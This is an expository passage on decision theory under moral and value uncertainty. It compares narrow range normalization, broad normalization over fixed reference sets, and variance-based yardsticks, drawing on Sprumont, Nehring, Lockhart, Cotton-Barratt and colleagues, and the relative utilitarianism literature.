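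- Independence of Inessential Expansions: adding options leaves society's ranking of the old lotteries unchanged, provided that nobody finds a new option better than their best old one or worse than their worst old one.
- Separability: society's ranking of x and y doesn't depend on the preferences of members who are indifferent between x and y.

Sprumont proves that a rule satisfies all five axioms if and only if it applies leximin to utilities normalized from 0 to 1. Roughly speaking, the Pareto Principle, Anonymity, Preference for Compromise and Separability force leximin, and Independence of Inessential Expansions forces the 0–1 scale. Separability is needed only to get from maximin to leximin when there are three or more people. Without it, the other four axioms still require society to prefer the option with the higher minimum normalized utility, and with only two people they imply Separability.

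Sprumont's argument for menu dependence uses three options, which can be taken from the four-option menu. When only a and b are available, H1 prefers a and H2 prefers b, so the normalized scores are (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b. A rule that treats the hypotheses alike and the options alike must rank them equally. When e is added, H1 ranks the options a, b, e, and H2 ranks them in the opposite order. Option b is now in the middle under both hypotheses, with scores of 0.7 and 0.45, while a is still best under H1 and worst under H2. In Sprumont's terms, b has become a compromise and a has become more extreme, so the rule should rank b above a, although no fact about either option has changed.

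Adding c afterwards is an inessential expansion, because c's value lies between those of a and e under both hypotheses. The rule may now choose c, but it must still rank a, b and e in the same order.

The example makes a good case for letting some comparisons depend on the menu, at least for anyone who values compromise. But Preference for Compromise is a very strong axiom. It applies even if each member finds z barely better than the worse of x and y. As Sprumont says, moving to z could then help its supporters much less than it hurts its opponents. If x and y tie, society must rank even such a poor compromise at least as high as either. Adding up normalized utilities satisfies the other four axioms, so only this one rules it out. A reader who finds the axiom too strong can keep the 0–1 scale and give up maximin.

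The 0–1 scale rests on Independence of Inessential Expansions, and Sprumont shows what could replace the scale without that axiom. One alternative scores an option by the share of all acceptable lotteries that a person finds no better than it. This rule satisfies the other four axioms, but its scores can change when redundant options are added. If the menu has one good option and one bad one, an even lottery between them scores 0.5. If an exact copy of the good option is added, the same lottery scores only 0.25, because more of the possible lotteries now give the good outcome a better-than-even chance.

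One could rule that out with a weaker axiom, under which adding options equivalent to existing lotteries makes no difference. Sprumont shows that this axiom isn't enough with two people. His counterexample is a rule that raises each person's normalized utility to a power taken from Nash's solution. It satisfies the weaker axiom and all the others but doesn't use the 0–1 scale. He leaves open whether the weaker axiom is enough with three or more people.

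So the theorem needs the stronger axiom, but Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason for it and writes that "the primary justification is practical convenience." A rule with this property is easier to use because only fairly radical changes in the menu affect its ranking. He also calls the focus on best and worst outcomes somewhat ad hoc, though natural and hard to avoid. His argument for compromise therefore supports menu dependence in general much better than it supports the form in which only the best and worst options count.

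### One agent that doesn't know the true state

Decision theorists have applied ideas similar to those in bargaining and social choice, which involve several people, to one person's decisions. De Clippel and Eliaz consider a person with several conflicting criteria, such as someone searching for an apartment, and show that the same analysis describes bargaining between two parties. The solution they characterize, also known as fallback bargaining, uses rankings instead of utilities. Each party starts from its favourite option and moves down its ranking until both accept the same one.

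Nehring's rule for a single uncertain decision-maker, which he axiomatized in 2000 as Simultaneous Expected Utility Maximization, does use utilities. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) explains the rule and its rationale. Each option's result depends on the true state of the world. A prior assigns a probability to each state, and the decision-maker considers a set of priors reasonable but cannot settle on one. An option is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every reasonable prior. If the priors disagree, the decision-maker suspends judgment.

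In such cases, the rule uses the extreme priors, which are the corners of the set. Every other reasonable prior is a mixture of them. Nehring scores each option under each extreme prior by its degree of implementation. This is the normalized score with expected utility under that prior in place of U_i, and with the minimum and maximum taken over the undominated options. The rule chooses the option whose lowest degree of implementation is highest. When comparing two options, it omits any prior under which they have the same expected utility, which resolves many ties. The result is a lexicographic version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with the extreme priors as the bargainers.

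The match is very close when value hypotheses replace states. If the agent is completely ignorant, every distribution of credence over the hypotheses is reasonable, and each extreme prior assigns all credence to one hypothesis. Expected utility under the extreme prior for hypothesis i is U_i, so the degree of implementation becomes the normalized score u_i. The restriction to undominated options matters only if a dominated option is the worst under some hypothesis.

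The match no longer holds if the agent is only partly ignorant. Nehring's states share one utility function, so an extreme prior that mixes two states can average their utilities, but value hypotheses have separate scales. Suppose the agent's credence in H1 lies between 1/3 and 2/3. With the original numbers for H1 and H2, option e has the highest expected utility under both extreme priors, so the rule picks it. If H2 is expressed in hundreds, the rule instead picks the earlier lottery between b and c. Under complete ignorance, the rule picks that lottery in either case. An agent therefore needs a common unit from another source before it can use rough credences in this way.

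Nehring defends five requirements for a robust choice:

- Admissibility: never choose a dominated option.
- Symmetry: if exchanging some states leaves the menu and the beliefs unchanged, the same exchange leaves the choice unchanged.
- Randomization: a lottery between two optimal options is also optimal.
- Redescription Invariance: merging states that no option on the menu distinguishes doesn't change the choice.
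- Independence: if every option on the menu is mixed in the same proportion with one fixed option, the choice changes only by the same mixing.

Most of these axioms make sense for value hypotheses. Symmetry reflects the lack of any reason to think one hypothesis more likely than another. Redescription Invariance treats hypotheses that agree about every option as one, so 99 hypotheses with a shared favourite may weigh no more than a single dissenter. Independence implies that adding a fixed amount to every option's utility in some state makes no difference. This already holds for value hypotheses, because the zero of each scale is arbitrary.

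These requirements still leave many choices open, so Nehring adds a consistency condition, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Equivalent Preference, to single out his rule. Sprumont describes his own Independence of Inessential Expansions as its direct counterpart, so the best and worst outcomes again enter through an axiom that exempts changes to them. Nehring has doubts about his condition, which he calls "fairly simplistic and suspiciously conventional". He expects his rule to prove too simple, but hopes it has the right overall character.

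### Why a robust choice may depend on the menu

Nehring is more confident about menu dependence itself. He introduces it with a version of Pascal's wager in which many gods each demand exclusive loyalty. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A life of faith is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another one does and −1 if there is no god. Blaise has no idea which god exists, if any. Each faith seems attractive taken alone, but he has no grounds for picking one over another, so he considers choosing at random. With m faiths, this has an expected value of −11 + 20/m if some god exists. For 25 faiths, that is −10.2, so a secular life is better whether or not a god exists.

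Picking one faith without randomizing would make sense for Blaise only if he gave its god a probability of at least 5%. His reasons are the same for every faith, so he would have to give each of the 25 rival gods at least 5%, and the total would exceed 100%. Nehring concludes that Blaise should live a secular life. Range normalization gives the same result. A secular life scores 0.05 if any god exists and 1 if none does, while the even lottery among the faiths scores 0.04 and 0.

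Suppose a repressive government bans every faith but one. Nehring denies that a secular life must still be better than the remaining faith just because it was better when all the faiths were available. The argument against each faith depended on its rivals being feasible, not merely conceivable. With only two options left, Blaise would toss a fair coin under Nehring's rule. This is the most direct support in this literature for scaling to the feasible options rather than a wider set, although the ban gives Blaise no new evidence about which god exists.

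The coin toss also ignores the stakes. The faith does better by 19 if its god exists, and a secular life does better by only 1 otherwise. Nehring concedes that this may seem counterintuitive, but replies that a decision-maker who finds the stakes decisive can give the god a probability of at least 5%, which makes the faith better under every reasonable prior. Ignoring the stakes is less of a loss between value hypotheses, because a gain of 19 under one hypothesis and a gain of 1 under another have no common unit. Nehring's remedy isn't available there for the same reason, since a minimum credence can't make the larger number a reason to choose the faith until the two units are made comparable.

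Nehring also shows that the conflict is general and does not depend on the wager's peculiar numbers. His example, adapted to three value hypotheses, compares two menus that both contain f and g.

| Option | Value under H1, H2, H3 | Scores on the first menu | Scores on the second menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0, 0, 0 | **0.4, 0.4, 0.4** | 0, 1, 1 |
| g | 3, −2, −2 | 1, 0, 0 | **0.6, 0.6, 0.6** |
| g′ | −2, 3, −2 | 0, 1, 0 | not available |
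| g″ | −2, −2, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | not available |
| h | 5, −5, −5 | not available | 1, 0, 0 |

On the first menu, g and its two mirror images are equally good candidates, so an agent with no reason to favour one could only choose among them at random with equal probability. That lottery is worth −1/3 under every hypothesis, which is worse than f, so the agent chooses f.

Subtracting 3 from every value under H1 on the second menu, and adding 2 to every value under H2 and H3, only moves the zero points. Option g is then worth 0 under each hypothesis, f is worth −3, 2 and 2, and h is worth 2, −3 and −3. H2 and H3 agree about every option, so they merge into one hypothesis, and f and h then have the same values with the two hypotheses swapped. An even lottery between f and h is worth −0.5 under both hypotheses, so the agent chooses g. Range normalization gives the same answers, but no step of the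 argument relies on it. An agent that avoids dominated options, treats the hypotheses symmetrically, accepts lotteries, merges hypotheses that agree and regards zero points as arbitrary must choose f over g from the first menu and g over f from the second.

Nehring notes that decision theorists already knew of this conflict in the 1950s, and that it probably contributed to their loss of interest in choice under complete ignorance. He thinks the mistaken assumption is the demand for consistency across menus. That demand is compelling when a choice expresses a judgment about which option is best. Someone who thinks an apple is better than a pear in one basket shouldn't think the pear is better in another. But the agent needs a rule for robust choice only because its judgments about what is better don't settle the choice. The rule picks the option with the most even support from the competing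 views, and that support depends on the alternatives. Nehring therefore treats robustness as a property of the endorsement of a choice rather than of the option itself.

This reply is persuasive if the agent has no further judgment to make. A critic could answer that one of the hypotheses is true and ranks f and g the same way on both menus. The agent therefore makes the wrong choice between them on exactly one of the two menus, whichever hypothesis is true. Nehring could accept this, since the agent can't tell which choice is the mistake and so would gain no knowledge by making the two choices agree.

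Nehring also shows that, under complete ignorance, consistency across menus, together with admissibility, a strong form of symmetry and aversion to ambiguity, leaves only a lexicographic version of maximin applied to the utilities without rescaling. He regards this rule as a "semi-rational" response to ignorance, because the worst prior alone can determine the choice. The rule is well defined in his setting, where all the states share one utility function, but not for value hypotheses, whose utilities are not comparable without rescaling. An agent that wants its choices to be consistent across menus therefore has to fix a common scale without reference to the present menu.

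### Fairness to people and ignorance about hypotheses

Much of the appeal of these axioms comes from fairness to people, but here they are applied to value hypotheses, at most one of which is true. The Pareto Principle is just as plausible in this setting, because if every hypothesis ranks x at least as high as y, then x is at least as good whichever of them is true. Separability is too, because a hypothesis that is indifferent between x and y gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

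Equal scores have no value of their own across hypotheses, because only one of the scores that the hypotheses assign to an option can describe what the agent achieves. When three people receive 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, by contrast, all three results occur, and the person with the least may have a complaint. The guarantee, 58.9% on the four-option menu, still has value across hypotheses, and the feasible range suits it because it covers everything the agent's choice can affect. But the guarantee counts 58.9% of a trivial range the same as 58.9% of an enormous one. People's equal claims can justify this when the scores belong to people, but for hypotheses the defence has to be that nobody can say which range is trivial.

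Monotonicity changes more when hypotheses replace people. Sprumont observes that it includes a solidarity requirement, under which everyone shares in an improvement, and that this requirement makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution egalitarian. Hypotheses have no claim to a share. An agent might still dislike a rule under which new options lower the value of its choice under H2, but it could reasonably accept that risk for a large enough improvement under H1. Sprumont also repeats the economist John Roemer's criticism that a set of attainable utilities can grow because resources increase or because preferences change, and that in the second case it makes no sense to require that nobody's utility fall. The same problem arises if an agent revises a hypothesis and the attainable scores change while its options stay the same.

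Applied to value hypotheses, Preference for Compromise becomes a principle of caution rather than fairness, like the earlier case for a coin flip between opposed favourites. Nehring adds a reason for lotteries that doesn't involve fairness to anyone. A lottery breaks ties between equally well-supported options in a controlled and even-handed way, rather than arbitrarily. This reason applies directly to hypotheses, but it doesn't fully justify Sprumont's axiom, which also favours compromises that are nearly worthless under every hypothesis.

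Symmetry also needs a new justification. Between people it expresses equal standing, which doesn't depend on evidence, whereas between hypotheses it expresses ignorance and is no longer justified once the agent has good reason to think one hypothesis more likely. Driesen drops symmetry for a different reason, that real negotiations are often lopsided, and characterizes weighted versions of the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If H1 has twice the weight of H2 on the four-option menu, the agent chooses a with probability 1/6 and b with probability 5/6, which scores 0.75 under H1 and 0.375 under H2. These weights set the ratio between the scores and aren't credences, so an agent that believes H1 is twice as likely as H2 would still need a reason to give it twice the score.

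Without weights, the choice of which hypotheses to include matters a lot. Suppose an agent has two options, x and y, and one hypothesis, under which x is better. It chooses x. If it then adds an implausible hypothesis under which y is better, it tosses a fair coin and chooses y half the time. Nehring recognizes this problem in his own setting, where suspending judgment between two options means failing to choose the better one half the time. He therefore puts the burden of proof on suspending judgment, which requires serious doubt and not just a lack of definite evidence. An agent that follows this advice would add a hypothesis only if it is prepared to let that hypothesis count as much as any other.

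## The case for scaling to a fixed, wider set of options

Narrow normalization gives a hypothesis full influence even on menus where the choice hardly matters if that hypothesis is true. In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart made this equal treatment of hypotheses explicit in a rule for moral uncertainty, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each situation, the best available action under each theory gets the same maximum degree of rightness, and the worst gets the same minimum. If a theory ranks all the actions equally, they all get the maximum. Lockhart combined this scale with expected rightness instead of maximin. MacAskill and colleagues compare the result to range voting, in which voters score every candidate on the same fixed scale and the highest total wins.

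The opposing view is that the agent should choose one scale, based on a wider set of options than any single decision offers, and use it for every decision.

### Equal ranges, unequal stakes

Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, found Lockhart's principle implausible because it treats theories equally even when they have different amounts of rightness at stake. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of choosing whether to lie, which might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. Lockhart's scale gives both theories the same range in that choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also object that narrow scales can produce cycles of choices across different sets of options, but they consider the neglect of stakes the more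 important fault.

This objection doesn't have to assume a comparison between theories, which nobody knows how to make. Under a utilitarian theory, the difference between telling a small lie and telling the truth is tiny compared with the difference between saving a thousand lives and not saving them. That theory's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities give the ratio between these two differences without reference to a second theory. Narrow normalization loses the ratio because it uses only the values on one menu.

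Add a third hypothesis, H3, to the four-option menu. It values a, b and c at 1 and e at 1.001. The normalized scores are:

| Option | H1 | H2 | H3 | Second-lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

All four options now have a lowest score of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin then compares their second-lowest scores, which changes the choice from c to e.

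A lottery's H3 score is the probability it gives to e. If the agent may use lotteries, it raises that probability as far as it can without pushing the H1 score below the H3 score, and gives the remaining probability to a, which scores highest under H1. The resulting lottery is half a and half e, which scores 0.5 under every hypothesis and gives the compromise options b and c no probability. Compared with the earlier lottery between b and c, the agent loses 0.89 of H1's original units and 89 of H2's, and gains 0.0005 of H3's.

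Those units aren't comparable, so the figures alone don't prove that the agent has made a mistake. A difference of 0.001 may be large under H3, depending on the values H3 assigns to other options. If those values run from 0 to 5, e's advantage is one five-thousandth of the range. If every option anyone will ever face is worth between 1 and 1.001, e's advantage is the whole range. Narrow normalization treats these two cases the same way.

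### The jump at indifference

Any advantage for e under H3, even a millionth, gives the same scores as an advantage of 0.001. If the advantage is exactly zero, H3 has no range to divide by and drops out, and the choice returns to c, or to the lottery between b and c. The original choice would also stand if e were worth 0.999 under H3 instead of 1.001, because a, b and c would then all score 1 under H3. A rounding error could therefore completely change the choice of an agent that estimates its hypotheses from data.

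Exact indifference needs more care under maximin than under a sum. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) scores every option 0 for a person who is indifferent among them, which doesn't change how the options' totals compare. Under maximin, a hypothesis that scored every option 0 would make them all tie, so the agent has to score them all 1, as Lockhart did, or leave the hypothesis out.

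A wider reference set makes such jumps rarer, since few hypotheses are close to indifferent about everything, but it can't rule them out. Some discontinuity may be unavoidable. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) cites Graciela Chichilnisky's proof that no continuous rule for combining von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences can both respect unanimity and treat everyone alike. The better objection to narrow normalization is that it makes jumps frequent, because hypotheses are often nearly indifferent among the options on a particular menu.

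### Setting the scale once

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the terms "narrow" and "broad" from the economist Amartya Sen. In their version of broad normalization, the agent finds each hypothesis's range on every set of options it might face, then takes a weighted average of those ranges. The weights come from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it held before it had any evidence. Dividing by this average gives every hypothesis the same average range, but not the same range in each decision.

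Suppose the prior gives equal probability to two decisions, one about whether to lie and one about how to spend a donation. A Kantian hypothesis has a range of 8 in the first and 2 in the second, while a utilitarian hypothesis has a range of 2 in the first and 8 in the second. Each hypothesis has an average range of 5. Dividing by that average gives the Kantian hypothesis a range of 1.6 for the lie and 0.4 for the donation, and the utilitarian hypothesis the reverse. Multiplying all the utilitarian values by 100 would not change these scaled ranges, because the utilitarian average would grow by the same factor.

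Current credences would be easier to find than a first prior, but they change as the agent learns and acts, and the scale would change with them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the agent could then be required to choose an option that it knows it would regret choosing.

A simpler proposal is to take the best and worst of all conceivable options. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, considered widening Lockhart's principle to all conceivable situations and found serious flaws in that version too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that, on many moral views, an option's value depends on what else is available. Such an option has no single value outside a menu. Averaging ranges over whole menus avoids this problem.

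### Relative utilitarianism

Economists have worked out the fixed scale most fully for people's preferences. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give that name to the rule that normalizes each person's utility between 0 and 1 and then adds the results. The rule's motivation is that we can't tell whose preference is stronger just from knowing that one person prefers x to y and another prefers y to x. We also need to see how both people compare x and y with other alternatives.

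Peitler and Schlag illustrate this with an example about five kindergarten children, which they credit to Pearce. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If x and y are the whole reference set, x scores 1 for each of the four children and 0 for the fifth, while y scores 0 for each of the four and 1 for the fifth. The sum favours x by 4 to 1. Leximin also favours x, because x has one score of 0 and y has four.

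We can now add four options that nobody can actually choose. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. For those four children, y now scores just under 1, because losing a toy is trivial compared with dying. Maximin and the sum both pick y. The options x and y haven't changed, but the scale now contains the information that makes y the obvious choice.

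When two parties disagree over two options, normalizing over only those options also produces a tie, even if one party has much more at stake. Peitler and Schlag consider a government deciding whether to let a monopolist charge two groups of customers different prices. They scale each group's benefit over all prices at or above cost. Allowing different prices then scores 0.25 for both groups, while requiring a single price scores about 0.33 for one group and 0.06 for the other. Maximin therefore favors allowing different prices, as does summing the scores if the groups are equally large.

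The formal arguments are evenly balanced. Peitler and Schlag require society's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, respect unanimous preferences and treat people alike. If the ranking of two options may not depend on the menu, but may depend (within limits) on preferences about unavailable options, the only possible rule adds up utilities scaled to all possible alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens's rule is of this kind. If the ranking may instead depend on the menu but not on those preferences, the only possible rule adds up utilities scaled to the menu. Neither theorem supports maximin, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom because it ranks a coin flip between two opposed options above both of them.

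Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, measure the strength of someone's preference for one lottery over another by the difference between the lotteries' 0–1 utilities. Since each utility is a probability of the best outcome, they also describe the difference as the probability premium the person would give up to have the better lottery. On the scale of the four-option menu, the preference for b over c has strength 0.2 under H1, and the preference for c over b has strength 0.25 under H2. If two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent too.

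They offer three reasons for measuring strength this way. Probability differences are a natural measure, they keep the arithmetic simple, and mixing the lotteries leaves equally strong opposing claims equally strong. They concede that all three reasons are contentious. They also treat the comparison between people as a normative judgment, on which everyone counts as having the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do.

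For value hypotheses, the corresponding judgment is that each has the same total amount at stake. A narrow scale requires this to hold on every menu, which is hard to believe of H3 and its thousandth of a unit, while a fixed scale requires it only for the reference set as a whole. This is still an assumption, since one theory might make everything matter more than another does. But an agent with no information about this can adopt it without contradicting what each hypothesis itself implies about decisions.

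### Levels on a wider scale

Most of this literature adds utilities, and the stakes argument works less well when the agent uses maximin. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues fix the average range but not the zero point, which is enough for comparing sums. Maximin also needs comparable levels. Karni and Weymark find in Karni's earlier work the assumption that people have equal utility when they have the same chance of getting their best outcome and otherwise get their worst. With this assumption, the agent could compare levels, and a score of 0.2 would mean the same under every hypothesis. But the level of a score depends on where the menu lies within the wider range, not on what is at stake in the decision.

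Suppose values in the wider set run from −10 to 10 under H1 and from −1000 to 1000 under H2. Under H3, they run either from 0 to 5 or from −3 to 2.

| Option | H1 | H2 | H3, from 0 to 5 | H3, from −3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| e | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2002 | 0.8002 |

H3's range is 5 whether its values run from −3 to 2 or from 0 to 5, and e's advantage under H3 is worth 0.0002. An agent that gave the three hypotheses equal credence and maximized the expected score would choose c in both cases, so the broad scale works as its supporters intend when scores are summed. Under maximin, the agent chooses c only if H3's values run from −3 to 2. If they run from 0 to 5, every option gets its lowest score from H3, and the agent picks e for certain, even when lotteries are available. In that case, H3's trivial preference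 has more influence than it had on the narrow scale.

Nothing on the menu can improve the agent's situation under H3 by more than 0.0002, so it is a weak defense of this result to say that the agent is badly off if H3 is true and that caution should attend to bad cases. A better repair keeps the wide unit and compares shortfalls. The agent measures how far each option falls below the best one on the menu under each hypothesis, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall across hypotheses is smallest. Option c has a largest shortfall of 0.25, against 0.275 for b and 0.5 for a and e, wherever H3's range lies. This rule always agrees with maximin on a narrow scale, because each hypothesis's best option scores exactly 1, but the two can differ on a wide scale, where only the shortfall rule reliably discounts a hypothesis with little at stake.

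### What belongs in the wider set

To use a broad scale, the agent has to know roughly where its options lie among all the options it might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that it often won't know this, whereas it can usually judge an option's position on the present menu much more easily. Range normalization needs somewhat less information than a measure based on the whole distribution, since it uses only the extremes. But a hypothesis drawn from everyday cases is least reliable about extreme outcomes.

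A wider set may have no best or worst option. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) note in *Fair Utilitarianism* that if an outcome is an amount of consumption, which can be any positive number, people who always want more have no best outcome, so the 0–1 scale is undefined. A large cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the cutoff. If the reference set for H1 and H2 runs up to 1,000,000 under H2 and otherwise matches the menu, none of the four options scores more than 0.001 under H2, and the best lottery gives e, H2's favourite, more than 99% of the probability. If the set instead runs down to −1,000,000 under H2, every option scores at least 0.999 under H2, and a gets nearly all the probability. Fleurbaey and Zuber mention a proposal that replaces the best outcome with a fixed reference point, a poverty-line income. That works for income because everyone prefers the poverty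 line to destitution, but rival accounts of value may rank two reference outcomes differently.

Even a bounded scale can give bad results if its range is wide enough. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist morality and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. If both theories' ranges are scaled to the same size, lying is as wrong under the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the utilitarian one. If Sophie maximizes expected value, she must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

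Maximin ignores credences, so it gives the same answer without such a calculation. Lying scores 0 under the absolutist view. Under the utilitarian view, if a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving a family of four raises the score by 4 in 20 billion, and both options score close to 0.5. The remote extremes make the differences between ordinary options so small under the utilitarian view that it has almost no influence on the choice. On the narrow scale, the two views would have tied. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude from Sophie's case that equal ranges are the wrong standard, and prefer equal variances.

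The agent must also decide which possible options belong in the reference set, and a single unavailable option can determine what it chooses. Suppose again that H1 and H2 are the only hypotheses, and that the reference set consists of the menu and one other option, r. Unless stated otherwise, r's values lie within the menu's range.

| Value of r | Lower score of a | Lower score of b | Lower score of c | Lower score of e |
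|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within both ranges | 0 | 0.45 | **0.5** | 0 |
| −1000 under H2 | 0.5 | **0.7** | 0.5 | 0 |
| −9000 under H2 | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −30 under H1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.7 | **0.75** |

Any of the four options can win depending on r, even though the agent can never choose r and its values for the four options stay the same. An option that is terrible under H2 pushes all the others toward the top of H2's scale, so H2 no longer determines their lowest scores. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may handpick the relevant set for each problem could justify almost any decision. Fixing the set in advance prevents the agent from adjusting it case by case, but whoever fixes it can still handpick it once.

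A natural restriction is to leave out unacceptable options, as Sprumont does. This makes good sense when the comparison is among people. If someone's favourite outcome is to enslave everybody else, that outcome shouldn't set the top of the scale society uses to measure his gain from a new road.

With value hypotheses, though, the restriction requires an answer to part of the question the agent is uncertain about. Suppose r is an atrocity under H2, worth −9000, and unremarkable under H1. If the agent excludes every option that is unacceptable under at least one hypothesis, it excludes r and chooses c. If it excludes only options that are unacceptable under all the hypotheses, it keeps r and chooses a. Both policies treat H1 and H2 alike, so equal treatment doesn't determine which to use. The utility functions don't show which options are unacceptable under each hypothesis either, because a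 utility function has no natural point below which options become unacceptable. Someone would have to draw the line from outside, perhaps using the law, and the agent would then apply that person's moral judgment under every hypothesis.

### A standard of correctness

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer the worry about usefulness by saying that they are proposing a "criterion of rightness", an account of which choice is correct under moral uncertainty. They treat the procedure people should follow when they can't work out the correct choice as a separate question. Many accepted standards are like this. Utilitarians, for example, can't list all the consequences of an action, but don't regard that as a refutation.

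The reply works well when a definite wider range exists but the agent can't calculate it. The agent may still have a rough idea that H3 has little at stake, and a rough correction would be better than treating a thousandth of a unit as H3's whole range. The reply doesn't help when the standard itself is missing or depends on an unexplained choice. An unbounded hypothesis has no range to estimate, and more knowledge of the options won't show whether r belongs in the set. In Sophie's case, the agent has all the information it needs, and scaling the hypotheses to equal ranges still gives the answer that led Cotton-Barratt and colleagues to reject that method.

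Peitler and Schlag favour scaling to the menu for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and for settings with no natural bounds. They favour scaling to the fixed set for public policy, where officials face a sequence of yes-or-no decisions and ought to be consistent over time. An agent that applies one rule to many decisions resembles those officials. But the officials in the pricing example could take the bounds of their scale from the problem, since no price was below cost and no customer could do worse than buy nothing. An agent choosing among general accounts of value usually has no such bounds.

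## The case for a different yardstick than best and worst

Narrow and broad range normalization both set the scale by the best and worst options and ignore how the rest are distributed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this is a mistake whichever set the two options come from. They contrast two kinds of theory. A Bipolar theory puts nearly every option at one of two levels. An example is a view on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and little else matters. An Outlier theory treats most options as roughly equal but rates a few as extremely good or bad.

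Suppose the reference set has 100 options. A Bipolar hypothesis gives 50 of them a value of 0 and the other 50 a value of 1, while an Outlier hypothesis gives one option a value of 0, one a value of 1 and the other 98 a value of 0.5. Both hypotheses have a range of 1. But two options drawn at random differ by the full range about half the time under the Bipolar hypothesis, and are exactly equal 96% of the time under the Outlier hypothesis. An agent that adds up range-normalized scores will therefore follow the Bipolar hypothesis in almost every choice. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so dividing by them instead would make score differences under the Outlier hypothesis about seven times larger relative to those under the Bipolar one.

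### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge yardsticks by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They motivate it with average and total utilitarianism, which can be calibrated against each other in ways that favor either one. If we treat the two as agreeing about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism has vastly more at stake in any real decision about population and almost always prevails, even at a low credence. If we treat them as agreeing about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism prevails instead.

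One could object that we owe fairness to people, not theories, and that some theories have more at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They defend it more modestly, as a way to keep a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes from dominating the decision, and to provide a scale when no true comparison exists.

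The principle also counts against two other proposals. Sepielli asked why one should equalize the best and worst values rather than the best and the mean, and Amartya Sen suggested a scale that amounts to equalizing the gap between the mean and the worst. If a hypothesis values 99 options at 1 and one at 0, the gap between its best and mean values is 0.01. If that hypothesis is inverted, so that 99 options are at 0 and one is at 1, the gap is 0.99. Dividing by the gap therefore magnifies the original hypothesis 99 times as much as its inverse. Sen's scale has the opposite bias.

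### Distance from indifference

A hypothesis that rates all options equally has no effect on how a weighted sum ranks them. The first formal argument for variance is therefore based on measuring a hypothesis's influence by its distance from the nearest such uniform hypothesis.

With n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. The uniform hypotheses form a diagonal line through that space. For H1 on the four-option menu, the point is (10, 7, 5, 0), and the nearest point on the line is the mean repeated four times, (5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5). The Euclidean distance between them is √53, or about 7.28. This is twice the standard deviation of 3.64, because the distance to the line is always the standard deviation times √n. (The article's proof treats the two as equal, but its conclusion holds because the missing factor is the same for every hypothesis.) Giving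 every hypothesis the same distance from the line therefore means giving them all the same variance.

Other distance measures lead to other yardsticks. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the nearest uniform hypothesis gives every option the median value, and equal distance means equal mean absolute deviation from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the nearest uniform hypothesis gives every option the value halfway between best and worst, and equal distance means equal range. So the argument for variance normalization also supports range normalization under a different metric.

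Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that Euclidean distance isn't obviously right. Its main attraction is that it treats all directions in the space alike. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) proves that, for preferences over lotteries, only one Riemannian metric, the round metric of a sphere, respects the symmetries of the space of utility functions. But Riemannian metrics are locally Euclidean by definition, so the theorem doesn't rule out the distances that lead to the range or the median deviation.

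On the four-option menu, the choice of unit hardly matters:

| Yardstick | H1 | H2 | H2 units per H1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 1000 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 3.64 | 366 | 101 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 3 | 312.5 | 104 |
| Mean difference between two options | 5.33 | 542 | 102 |
| Best minus mean | 4.5 | 462.5 | 103 |

### Voting power

The second argument uses an idea from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine an agent that maximizes expected value, before anything is known about how its credence is divided among theories. They add a tiny amount of credence p to one theory and ask how likely this is to change the agent's choice.

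The change reverses the order of options A and B only if the two are already almost tied and the theory favours the one slightly behind. The chance of this is proportional to p times the difference between A and B under the theory. Summed over all pairs, this makes a theory's power proportional to the mean difference between two options, so equal power requires equal mean differences.

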